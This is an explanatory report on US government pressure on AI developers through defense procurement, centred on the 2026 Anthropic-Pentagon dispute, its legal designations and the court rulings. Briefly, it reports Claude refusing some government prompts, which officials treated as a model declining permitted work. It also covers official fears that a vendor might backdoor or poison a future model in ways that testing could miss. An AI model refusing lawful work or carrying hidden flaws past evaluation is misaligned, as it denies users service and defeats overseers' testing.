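# Government Leverage over AI Developers through Defense Contracts and Procurement

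## What can the US government do to an AI company without ordering it to act?

The United States government buys artificial intelligence as well as regulating it. Its biggest technology buyer is the Department of Defense, or the Pentagon, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025. Officials can pressure AI companies by awarding or withholding contracts, setting conditions on sales, or excluding a company, even when no law requires the company to do what they ask. In February 2026, the government broke off its dealings with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, after the company refused to drop two restrictions on military use. Officials could put similar pressure on a company that stopped work on a model because it thought the model was dangerous.

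A safety pause is a developer's own decision to stop training (building a new model), internal use (its own staff and software running a finished model), or release (making the model available to customers). A developer can withhold a model from customers while its engineers keep using it, or stop training while it keeps selling its existing models.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided one of Anthropic's suits against the government in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The court found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once it is running on Pentagon systems, and that a new version has to replace the old one completely. If Anthropic paused training or release, the Pentagon would therefore keep the Claude model it has but not get the next one. If Anthropic paused only its internal use of models, the Pentagon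 would not directly lose anything.

Pressure is government action that makes it harder for a company to refuse a demand but leaves it legally free to do so. If an agency cancels a contract because the supplier will not change its terms, the supplier loses the revenue but can keep its terms. Legal compulsion is an order that the company must obey or face penalties. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the president can require a company to fill national defense orders ahead of its other business, and the company cannot legally decline because it dislikes the customer. Seizure is the extreme form of compulsion. A threat to compel is still pressure until the government issues the order.

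### How the Pentagon buys AI

In July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million (CDAO, 2025). A ceiling is the most the government may spend under an agreement, and it can commit far less. When OpenAI won its agreement in June 2025, the Pentagon committed just under $2 million (Breaking Defense, 2025). At the end of March 2026, the total committed was still about $2.0 million, according to HigherGov, a site that republishes federal contract data, although the Pentagon had by then extended the agreement by a year, to June 2027. Headlines about a "$200 million contract" can thus overstate what a company would lose if the government ended the agreement.

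OpenAI's and Anthropic's agreements are "other transactions", which fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main rulebook for contracts. Commercial AI firms have reasons to like this form. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at such firms and concluded that traditional defense contracting put them off and that they wanted contracts they could negotiate, sign quickly and adjust as the work went on.

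In a dispute under an ordinary federal contract, a supplier usually has to keep working and seek money afterwards, through a procedure set by Congress. That procedure does not apply to other transactions, as the procurement lawyer Tillipman (2026) explained in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, so their flexibility leaves the supplier with only the termination rights and remedies it negotiated. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) likewise reported that a supplier's rights depend on how the government buys, the type of contract and its terms.

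The military gets much of its access to these models through other companies. The July 2025 announcement also described access through Ask Sage, which powers a language-model workspace for the Army, and through the department's own data platforms, including the Maven Smart System. Maven comes from the software company Palantir, and Claude reached classified networks through it. Cloud companies test each new Claude model with the Pentagon before it goes into service. When an intermediary holds the government contract, the developer's terms may be in a private agreement with that intermediary. Tillipman pointed out that the developer's own deal with the government may then not determine how soldiers and analysts use the model. Officials can also put pressure on the intermediary.

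A developer needs security approvals before it can do defense work, and officials control those approvals. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting for a Top Secret facility clearance, which allows a company to support classified projects. In June 2025 it also obtained authorization for Claude under FedRAMP, the federal program that approves cloud services, at the highest levels for unclassified and controlled unclassified information. The slow process gives an approved supplier some protection, because a replacement has to go through it too. When the government cut Anthropic off, it gave the Pentagon six months to stop using Claude.

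The last element is the usage policy, which lists what customers may not do with the developer's model. Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one. It permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, for example, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The California district court called the policy "a purely contractual limit", because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. OpenAI also attached its usage policies to its 2025 agreement. In a later deal, it said it would keep its model in the cloud and run its own filters there, which would let it block a use in practice as well as object to it under the contract.

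### Forms of pressure, from mildest to strongest

The mildest thing an agency can do is **withhold an award** and buy from somebody else. The company forgoes the income, experience and standing that the work would have brought. The purchasing office makes this decision; CDAO made the 2025 awards on its own authority. The California district court struck down most of what the government did to Anthropic, but accepted that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". That freedom has a constitutional limit, since courts have allowed suppliers to sue when an agency refused them contracts in retaliation for their speech. In such cases judges weigh the speech against the government's interests as a customer, and they give the government more latitude than they would if it were acting as a regulator. The motive can be hard to prove because an official who passes over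 a bidder need not announce why. The California court observed that the Pentagon could enforce an order against contractors by "quietly declining" to sign future contracts with those who disobeyed it.

**Cancelling a contract** takes away something the company already has. The agency that signed the contract normally decides, and ordinary federal contracts let it end the work "for convenience", even if the supplier is not at fault. The president can also direct every agency at once, as Donald Trump did with Anthropic. What the company loses depends on the agreement. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchasing deals for the whole government, ended Anthropic's place in its OneGov program. Josh Gruenbaum, the official in charge, said the company's products would no longer be available to any of the three branches through pre-negotiated contracts, PYMNTS reported. Anthropic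 lost easier access to government buyers more than a fixed sum of money. In 2026 GSA gave agencies more than two years of discounted access to OpenAI's ChatGPT under the same program. A competitor without such a deal has to persuade each agency separately, if the agency is allowed to buy from it at all.

Officials can go further by **rewriting the standard terms** for all their purchases. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the government use a model for every lawful purpose, into all its contracts for AI services within 180 days. The General Services Administration then drafted its own clause for civilian purchases, which the law firm McGuireWoods says would go into all solicitations and contracts for AI capabilities. The head of a department or purchasing agency can start such a change without a vote in Congress,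 and it applies even to companies that have had no dispute with the government. They can no longer sell to the government and keep their own restrictions. The Pentagon's requirements can also become de facto rules outside the military, as Axios pointed out in *AI policy's new power center* (2026). Tillipman called the result "regulation by contract" and objected that it lacks the public deliberation behind a statute. Hegseth, however, told Anthropic in person that no supplier should hold a veto over the department.

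**Excluding a supplier** prevents it from competing. The usual route is suspension or debarment, which comes with procedural protections for the company. Other contractors may not then give the excluded firm a subcontract worth more than $45,000, except for off-the-shelf products or for a compelling reason. A supply-chain risk designation is a separate measure, a formal finding by the defense secretary that a supplier's products endanger government systems. The defense secretary can make it without the usual advance hearing. The company loses the right to supply the systems concerned, directly or as a subcontractor. Anthropic received designations under two separate statutes. The California court rejected one in August 2026, while a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September, as reported in Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*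 (2026). Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

**Pressing suppliers and customers** extends the dispute to the company's private business. The bluntest form is a secondary boycott, an order that third parties stop dealing with a company if they want to keep their own government work. Hegseth announced one in February 2026, when he declared that no "contractor, supplier, or partner" of the military could do any business with Anthropic. Read literally, that covered firms that sell to Anthropic as well as those that buy from it. The government later conceded that no statute authorized the order. By then, more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic in alarm, and one partner had switched to a competitor's model for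 non-defense work with the Food and Drug Administration.

A narrower measure can spread in the same way. As MeriTalk described it, the designation still in force stops contractors from using Anthropic's models on defense contracts. But after the September ruling, Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, written by attorneys at Blank Rome, suggested that contractors assess whether to eliminate Anthropic's products entirely. A firm may find it easier to drop Claude everywhere than to prove that it never used Claude in its military work. An official starts this process, but managers and lawyers at other companies decide how far it goes, and they have good reason to be cautious.

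The strongest pressure is the **threat of compulsion**. Three days before the break, Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might use the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude without the restrictions. Trump later threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the phase-out. The statutory power belongs to the president, but a cabinet member can make the threat, as Hegseth did. The threat can change the bargaining even if nobody carries it out. A supplier that dislikes an offer can normally refuse it and lose the sale, and Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor. A credible threat of compulsion makes it uncertain whether the supplier can refuse.

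### Losing a customer and losing a market

A company that loses one customer can work out the cost and decide whether its principles are worth it. Anthropic's agreement with CDAO was worth at most $200 million over two years, but the company estimated that the full set of measures against it would cut its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50 to 100 percent and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Most of that money would have come from buyers who had no complaint about Claude. Tech Policy Press' *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, written before the designation, predicted that it would probably push other federal agencies to drop the company too, and called it a move from a procurement disagreement to "coercive leverage".

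The California district court made a similar legal distinction. It treated ending a contract or refusing to award one as a use of the contractual power any customer has, but barring a company from all federal work and forbidding others to trade with it as an exercise of sovereign power. When the government exercises sovereign power, it gets none of the extra latitude that courts allow it as a customer. The court also held that a company has a protected interest in being considered for government contracts on equal terms, whether or not it already has one.

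It is harder to say how much a company would suffer. The billions are Anthropic's own estimate, made in a lawsuit where it needed to show serious harm. In April, the appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation before it, seeing only "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". Government lawyers pointed to reports from April and June that Anthropic's revenue was growing. The California court gave those reports little weight because it had blocked the measures before it on March 26. The boycott and the government-wide ban had been in force for only four weeks, too short to show what a lasting exclusion would cost.

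## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms?

The ban and the boycott followed months of negotiation over how the military could use Claude. Anthropic had not paused the training, internal use or release of any model, and it wanted to keep the Pentagon as a customer. It refused only to let the Pentagon use Claude for two purposes.

Anthropic and the government agree on most of what happened. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her August 2026 order, which went largely against the government. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon a month later and gave more weight to a few episodes in which Claude or Anthropic had caused officials trouble.

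### From the July agreement to GenAI.mil

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon also had Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users that Anthropic supplied through partner companies. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic, worth up to $200 million, to help it adopt AI across the department. A month later Anthropic and the General Services Administration announced a deal to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government.

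Anthropic's restrictions on autonomous warfare and on surveillance of Americans applied throughout this period, including when officials granted the company its security approvals. Anthropic told the court that, outside the later contract talks, it had heard only praise from government customers about Claude's performance. The one known difficulty came in 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result. The appeals court noted that Anthropic's restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked "on more than one occasion", and counted this in the Pentagon's favor.

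Refusals like these come from Anthropic training Claude to avoid certain behavior, not from a contract. Anthropic also runs safeguards that look for harmful activity as it happens, and it binds customers to a usage policy. Claude Gov has only a limited version of the safeguards, a monitor that records risk scores but cannot block anything. Anthropic cannot see the scores. The negotiations concerned the usage policy, and changing it would not by itself have changed the model's training. This helps explain why the Pentagon later talked about trust as well as contract terms.

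The talks began in fall 2025 over a new use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the platform that gives Pentagon staff commercial language models for unclassified work. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, negotiated with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They traded emails and draft contract language between December 4, 2025 and March 4, 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic – Pentagon emails reveal the real fight*, concluded from the emails that the dispute was over guardrails, not access.

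### The two restrictions and the argument about a veto

Anthropic would not allow Claude to be used for lethal autonomous warfare. The appeals court said this could mean Claude identifying a military target by itself, deciding that the conditions for an attack were met, and launching the strike. Amodei's objection was mostly practical, so it could stop applying as models improve. Anthropic did not think Claude could do this reliably yet, and a mistake would have grave consequences.

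Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance of Americans was harder to resolve. It was also partly about reliability, since Anthropic worried that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". But Amodei also argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". An agency could therefore obey the law and still do what the company thought was wrong, and a more capable model would make that easier.

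Anthropic gave two reasons for its limits, one technical and one based on its values. In a January 15 email, Amodei told Michael that the company had based its proposals on its knowledge of "how these particular models behave" and was not second-guessing the military's expertise. In court, the company added that giving up the limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". The two reasons are compatible, but officials could accept the first and still resent the second. Hegseth later spoke of "the ideological whims of Big Tech".

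The Washington Times (2026) reported that the Pentagon denied planning to use Claude for either purpose. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) quotes Michael as telling CBS News that federal law and Pentagon policy already barred both. He argued that, beyond those rules, people have to trust the military to act properly.

The Pentagon objected to the restrictions, even if neither side wanted these uses, because somebody has to interpret them. When a contract forbids "mass surveillance", a person must decide whether a given operation counts, and officials did not want a supplier to have any part in that decision. Hegseth made the democratic version of this argument in his February 27 post, saying that the president and the American people decide what the armed forces do, "not unelected tech executives". On this view, a company may refuse to sell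 to the military, but it may not keep a say over lawful operations after a sale.

Michael recalled a meeting on December 4 at which Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the red lines. He thought this would give Anthropic an "approval role in the operational decision chain". An officer planning an operation would understandably not want to depend on that call, even if Anthropic meant the offer as a concession.

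An unnamed Anthropic executive also commented to one of the Pentagon's software vendors about the use of Claude in a military operation. Michael described the comment as questioning whether the use was proper, but Lin pointed out that the government's files do not show what the executive's concern was. Michael identified nothing that Anthropic had done to stop the use, and Amodei had told the Pentagon, before it acted against the company, that Anthropic did not object. The appeals court described a dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an ongoing operation overseas, which left the department "uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed and intended". The government has not shown that Anthropic ever blocked an operation, but the Pentagon can fairly claim that the restrictions led to an argument about one while it was under way.

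### The January memorandum

On January 9, 2026, Hegseth extended the demand on Anthropic to all the department's AI contracts. He imposed the "any lawful use" clause in his AI strategy memorandum, in a subsection on "Responsible AI" headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

That left Michael with less room to negotiate. Before January 9 he was bargaining over one supplier's terms, but afterwards exempting Anthropic would have meant departing from the secretary's own written instruction, and other suppliers could have asked for the same treatment. He and Amodei still kept exchanging drafts for almost two more months.

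The disagreement was also becoming public. In January Amodei published a long essay calling for a "hard line against AI abuses within democracies", and on February 12 he discussed the subject in an interview with the New York Times. Reporters described both sides' positions, citing people familiar with the talks, and quoted Hegseth as saying that the department would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars". Michael and Amodei's emails stayed polite, though both men complained about the "noise" and Amodei was unhappy about what senior officials were saying in public.

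### The last week of February

Hegseth met Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, on February 24. According to Heck, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he said he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. He did not say that Anthropic's models were unsafe or insecure.

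He then gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on Friday, February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon and every other agency, or he might compel it under the Defense Production Act. These threats rested on conflicting premises, since a designation assumes that Anthropic is a danger to the military and compulsion assumes that the military badly needs its product. They still worked well enough together as bargaining, because Anthropic had three days to decide and could not tell whether it would lose its government market or its control over Claude if it refused.

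Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. He accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and said Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. But he said some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do", and that the company could not "in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. Michael wrote that the department would always follow the law but would "not bend to whims of any one for-profit tech company".

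At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, Trump posted on Truth Social that he was directing every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" that had tried to "strong-arm" the military into obeying its terms of service instead of the Constitution. Agencies "like the Department of War" would get six months to phase out the products.

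A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and he ordered military contractors to stop doing business with it. He accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" and said its true objective was to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He called the decision final and said Anthropic would have to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

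Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026) cites a source who said Michael was on the phone offering Anthropic a deal as Hegseth posted. By the same account, the deal would have required Anthropic to allow the collection or analysis of data on Americans, including their locations, their web browsing and financial information bought from data brokers.

That detail comes from a single anonymous source, but if it is right, the two sides had a practical disagreement. The Pentagon could say that the law already forbade mass surveillance, and Anthropic could reply that lawmakers had not anticipated the purchase of records from brokers for Claude to analyze. A clause allowing all lawful uses would then have permitted something Anthropic regarded as surveillance.

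Anthropic said the same evening that it would challenge the designation in court. In a blog post quoted in The Nightly's *Pentagon declares Anthropic a threat to national security*, it called the designation "legally unsound" and said the government had never before publicly applied one to an American company. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. In an angry memo to staff, Amodei called the deal's safety terms "safety theater" and said the government disliked Anthropic because the company had not supported Trump, had backed AI regulation and had held to its red lines.

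### The designation

The United States went to war with Iran the next day, before the paperwork for Hegseth's decision existed. Michael completed a four-page risk memo on March 2, and Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. Anthropic received his letter on March 4. The designation took effect immediately, with no end date, and the company had thirty days to appeal.

The designation that Lin reviewed rested on Section 3252, the Pentagon's own statute for excluding suppliers from national security systems. The other designation rested on Section 4713, part of a 2018 law on federal supply chain security. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court in its brief that the full determination under Section 4713 was dated March 3 but did not reach the company until March 19. By then, the company had already sued in both courts.

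The Pentagon made the designation public on March 5, saying that it had "officially informed Anthropic leadership". Fortune (2026) wrote that this appeared to end any chance of further negotiation. Trump told Politico that he had fired Anthropic "like dogs". Amodei sounded more conciliatory, saying that his top priority was to ensure the armed forces did not lose important tools "in the middle of major combat operations".

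### How quickly the civilian agencies complied

Civilian agencies acted without waiting for this paperwork. On the Friday of Trump's post, GSA suspended all Anthropic models on USAi, its shared AI service for agencies, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. State Department staff received instructions "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP and strip them out as a sub", meaning a subcontractor. The reason given in the messages was "per POTUS".

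On Saturday the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to authorize a Claude model, saying its use was now "strictly prohibited". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced on Monday that his department was ending all use of Anthropic's products, and its staff had lost access by the end of the week. The National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's models, and it sent the company stop-work orders.

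Trump had given agencies that relied on Claude six months to phase it out, but many acted within hours or days. Neither the personnel office nor the Treasury used autonomous weapons, and their staff could follow the president's order by turning Claude off, without needing a view on Anthropic's restrictions. The Department of Health and Human Services did not tell employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives" until March 2, when it was already preparing to disable its version of Claude.

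Anthropic had been negotiating with Pentagon officials about military uses, but it lost customers across the civilian government over a single weekend. That speed matters for any company that expects a dispute with one department to stay within that department. Anthropic got some legal protection on March 26, when Judge Lin temporarily blocked the government-wide ban.

### Talks that went on after the break

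Michael completed his memo supporting the designation on March 2, and Hegseth signed the designation on March 3. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract after going over the latest draft with the department's lawyers. "I think we are very close here," he wrote, adding that he hoped the new wording would work because he was running out of time.

Lin found this hard to reconcile with Michael's memo, in which he called Anthropic a hostile company and an "unacceptable" risk. The judge concluded that the government was negotiating a contract with Anthropic in private while punishing it in public for its criticism. Government lawyers argued that the Pentagon would not have kept negotiating after Anthropic's public statements if the dispute had really been about what the company said.

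A third possibility is that Michael wanted the contract and saw the designation as leverage to get it, or at least as unnecessary if the contract was good enough. The email is consistent with this but does not prove it, because he did not say what would happen to the designation if Amodei agreed. Either way, the harshest measure so far had not stopped the bargaining. The correspondence in the court record ends that day. At about the same time, the news site The Information published Amodei's angry memo to his staff, and the government later cited the article in court as a reason to distrust the company.

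A new model revived official interest in Anthropic within weeks. On April 7 the company announced Project Glasswing, a program to use its Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity. It had briefed senior officials at several agencies before letting anyone outside the company use Mythos. It later gave government partners access and committed resources to securing critical software at no cost to national security customers. On April 17 Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss how they might work together, and Anthropic described the talks as "productive and constructive."

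Around the same time, according to news reports that Lin cited, the White House budget office was preparing rules under which agencies could use Mythos, and NASA and the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it. NASA had cut off at least some of its access to Anthropic's services only weeks before, but by April it could use them again because Lin's injunction had lifted the general ban. The National Security Agency's use is harder to explain, because the agency is part of the Pentagon and the designation under Section 4713 was still in force.

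Lin noted that the government had offered no evidence to explain why it would work on such projects with a company it considered an intolerable risk. One plausible explanation is that agencies found Mythos too useful to go without. If so, a developer with a model that officials badly want keeps some bargaining power even after the government blacklists it. But the work on Mythos did not end the dispute over Claude, in which Anthropic's two restrictions remained the obstacle.

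### How the Pentagon removed Claude

The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, and began replacing Claude. On March 5, its chief information officer had told the department's leaders to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days, or by about the beginning of September. Lin's injunction expressly left the Pentagon free to switch to other suppliers, as long as it did so lawfully.

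The move away from Anthropic's models ran slightly late. On September 10, Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The military had switched Maven months earlier. By early October, the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products.

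Michael said that the transition had "been great", that service members on Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude, and that they found xAI's Grok far faster than both. Michael had a strong incentive to say so and offered no measurements. One official who uses GenAI.mil was less positive, telling Vincent that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home produced as much as four hours on government systems. But this official blamed the platform, which did not let users build agents or connect the AI to their email, so the comparison is weak evidence that the replacement models are worse than Claude.

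Michael also conceded that, regardless of Anthropic's terms, the Pentagon had made a mistake by being "solely reliant on one model", because it would have been in trouble if that model's maker had fallen behind its competitors. He now wanted several suppliers. The department had needed about seven months to replace Claude, in wartime and with other companies ready to sell, and Anthropic's position was strongest during that period. A developer that refused the Pentagon's terms today would be one of several suppliers, and officials could move its work to the others more easily.

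The dispute continued into the autumn. In early September, a day after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick commented on Anthropic, Michael posted on X that the company was still a supply-chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. When the appeals court upheld the Section 4713 designation later that month, Anthropic said it respectfully disagreed, Defense News reported. The company requested a rehearing on October 13. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because the court has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

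## Can the government lawfully blacklist a company over its terms?

Two federal courts gave opposite answers to this question in 2026. On August 27, Judge Lin threw out the designation under Section 3252, together with Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. On September 25, a panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under Section 4713. The judges disagreed about why the Pentagon had acted, but they also applied different statutes, and Section 4713 is easier for the government to satisfy.

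### Two definitions of a supply-chain risk

Congress created the Section 3252 power in the defense authorization act for 2011, when it worried that a globalized technology industry had left military networks open to attack. The power covers only national security systems, such as those for intelligence, weapons and the command of forces. Section 4713, which dates from 2018, applies across the federal procurement system, according to the law firm Jones Walker. Any agency head can use it.

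Both definitions start with the risk that somebody will sabotage a system or product, or maliciously add an unwanted function. They differ in these respects:

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the threat | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What else that party might do | "otherwise subvert" the system | "extract data, or otherwise manipulate" the product |
| Stages of the product's life | Design through maintenance | The same, plus disposal and retirement |
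| Feared result | Spying, denial, disruption, or an effort to "otherwise degrade" the system | Spying, denial, disruption, or an effort to "otherwise manipulate" the product or its data |
| What the law protects | National security systems | Covered information technology and the information on it |

The word "adversary" has mattered most. In 2012, Pentagon instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". An American company that argues openly over a contract does not fit that description well. Section 4713, however, does not require the government to call the supplier an enemy.

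The verbs also matter, because subverting a system means undermining it, whereas a supplier could arguably manipulate a product just by building in limits on what customers can do with it. But "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage and malice, so a judge could conclude that it covers only similarly hostile acts.

The procedures differ too. Under Section 3252 the defense secretary must consult procurement officials, then find in writing that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The secretary must also tell the relevant committees of Congress which less intrusive measures the department considered and why they would not work. The Pentagon's regulations also require a joint recommendation from senior officials, based on a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Lin presumed that Congress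 left out the usual advance hearing because it had in mind foreign enemies, most of whom have no right to due process.

Under Section 4713 the agency head makes the same two findings and specifies which kinds of purchasing action those findings allow. But the agency head must first notify the supplier and let it respond, unless an urgent national security interest requires immediate action. In that case the notice can come as soon as practicable after the agency has dealt with the emergency. Section 4713, which has the broader definition, therefore gives a supplier more opportunity to respond, at least on paper. Anthropic got its notice only after Hegseth had made his determination.

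Challenges under the two statutes also go to different courts. A supplier excluded under Section 4713 has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, and the law bars every other court from reviewing the action. Section 3252 has no such provision, so Anthropic challenged that designation in a federal trial court in California, along with Trump's ban and Hegseth's order. It filed that case and its D.C. Circuit petition on March 9. Because the challenges were split between courts, Lin did not rule on Section 4713, and the D.C. Circuit did not rule on the president's ban.

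Section 3252 contained one possible obstacle to a lawsuit. When the Pentagon limits what it discloses about a designation, the statute bars any federal court from reviewing action "under such authority." According to an early legal analysis in Lawfare, Anthropic had several ways around this, including the argument that the bar might cover only the decision to withhold information. The government ultimately filed its entire record on the public docket, and Lin decided the case.

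### The Pentagon's four-page risk assessment

The only analysis behind the Section 3252 designation was a memo by Emil Michael. Michael wrote that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation". He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation if the company thought the military had crossed one of its red lines. He also warned that Claude could "drift", or get worse, as Anthropic introduced new data, and that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party", perhaps with hidden biases or backdoors.

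The rest of the memo concerned Anthropic's conduct. Michael cited the contract terms, the supposed approval role, the question about an active operation, and the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

The evidence in the California case contradicts the claims about disabling and drift. Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public sector business, stated in a sworn declaration that the company loses all access to a model after delivering it. A deployed model is also static, so it does not degrade on its own. The government offered nothing to rebut this account.

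Michael changed his position during the lawsuit. On March 17 he told the court it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In a second declaration a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk in new versions of Claude. By the summer, government lawyers were writing that real-time access "is not DoW's true concern".

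The remaining fear was that Anthropic might "poison" a future model before delivering it, which is harder to rule out. The Pentagon's testers give each new model prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. The government produced no evidence that this testing would miss a planted flaw. Still, no set of prompts covers every situation, so a model that misbehaved only in rare circumstances might pass. Lin answered that the danger was not urgent, because the Pentagon decides when to install a new model, and that many other technology suppliers could also slip something harmful into an update. The government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other black-box model, which left its case against Anthropic in particular resting on trust.

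Ramasamy's evidence does not settle the issue of the refusals that Anthropic trains into Claude. A model that nobody can access from outside can still refuse a task, and it may keep refusing for as long as the Pentagon uses that version. This issue became central in the D.C. Circuit.

### Judge Lin's ruling

On free speech, Lin had to decide whether Anthropic's public statements were "a substantial motivating factor" in the government's actions. Government lawyers argued that the case involved a contract and no protected speech. Lin rejected that argument, relying on Supreme Court decisions in which free speech claims had arisen from contract talks and business relationships. She judged motive from the officials' own words. Hegseth had complained of arrogance and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael had listed Anthropic's behavior in the press among the reasons the risk had grown.

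The government then had to show that it would have taken the same measures if Anthropic had refused quietly, and Lin held that it had failed to do so. The two restrictions had been in force for two years without anyone at the Pentagon calling them a security risk, and Hegseth threatened a designation only after newspapers had reported the dispute. Lin also cited a filing from the summer in which the government said the Pentagon feared secret changes to Claude "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". She read this as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided the measures by accepting the terms.

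The judge reached the same result under the more lenient test for a government acting as a customer, because the measures went so far beyond the danger the government had cited. Trump's ban, for instance, covered agencies with no part in national security. At the hearing, she had asked whether cancelling a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

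The due process claim depended on whether Anthropic had lost something the Constitution protects. Courts look for "stigma-plus", which is damage to reputation combined with the loss of a legal right or status. Lin found both, because officials had branded the company a danger to the country and it could no longer compete for federal work. She drew on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier about Hesai, a firm the Pentagon had labeled a "Chinese military company". Unless the government can show real urgency, it must notify such a company before acting, disclose its unclassified evidence and accept a written reply.

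An advance hearing could have made a difference here, because Michael's main technical fear was based on a misunderstanding of how Anthropic delivers its models. The company could have corrected it in a letter, but it learned the factual basis for the designation only through the lawsuit.

Lin also concluded that Congress had aimed the definition in Section 3252 at "covert acts or hacks", whereas Anthropic had stated its position openly. She reasoned that a supplier does not become a potential adversary of the United States by asking probing questions or stubbornly insisting on its terms, even if officials come to distrust it. She called the government's reading "breathtakingly broad" because it would let a defense secretary designate any supplier he found too difficult.

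The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Hegseth declared that no less intrusive measure was available, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one. His six letters to congressional committees were identical and omitted the discussion that the statute requires. The risk assessment also came from the wrong official. Michael said his office had taken over such assessments for AI after a reorganization, but the Pentagon had not amended the regulation that assigns them to the under secretary for intelligence. Government lawyers called these errors harmless, but Lin disagreed, because Hegseth might have decided differently with fuller information.

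Finally, she held that the official reasons were a pretext. Hegseth announced the result on a Friday, and Michael dated the supporting analysis the following Monday. The only earlier document was a contractor's due diligence report from February 26, which contained no evidence of the risks in the memo.

Anthropic argued that the president had no power to order every agency to stop using a company's products, but Lin found that argument too weak to succeed. She instead ruled against the ban because it was retaliatory and came without a hearing. The case would be different if a president gave a neutral reason and followed the proper procedures.

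### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined him. They held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding that Claude posed a risk covered by Section 4713.

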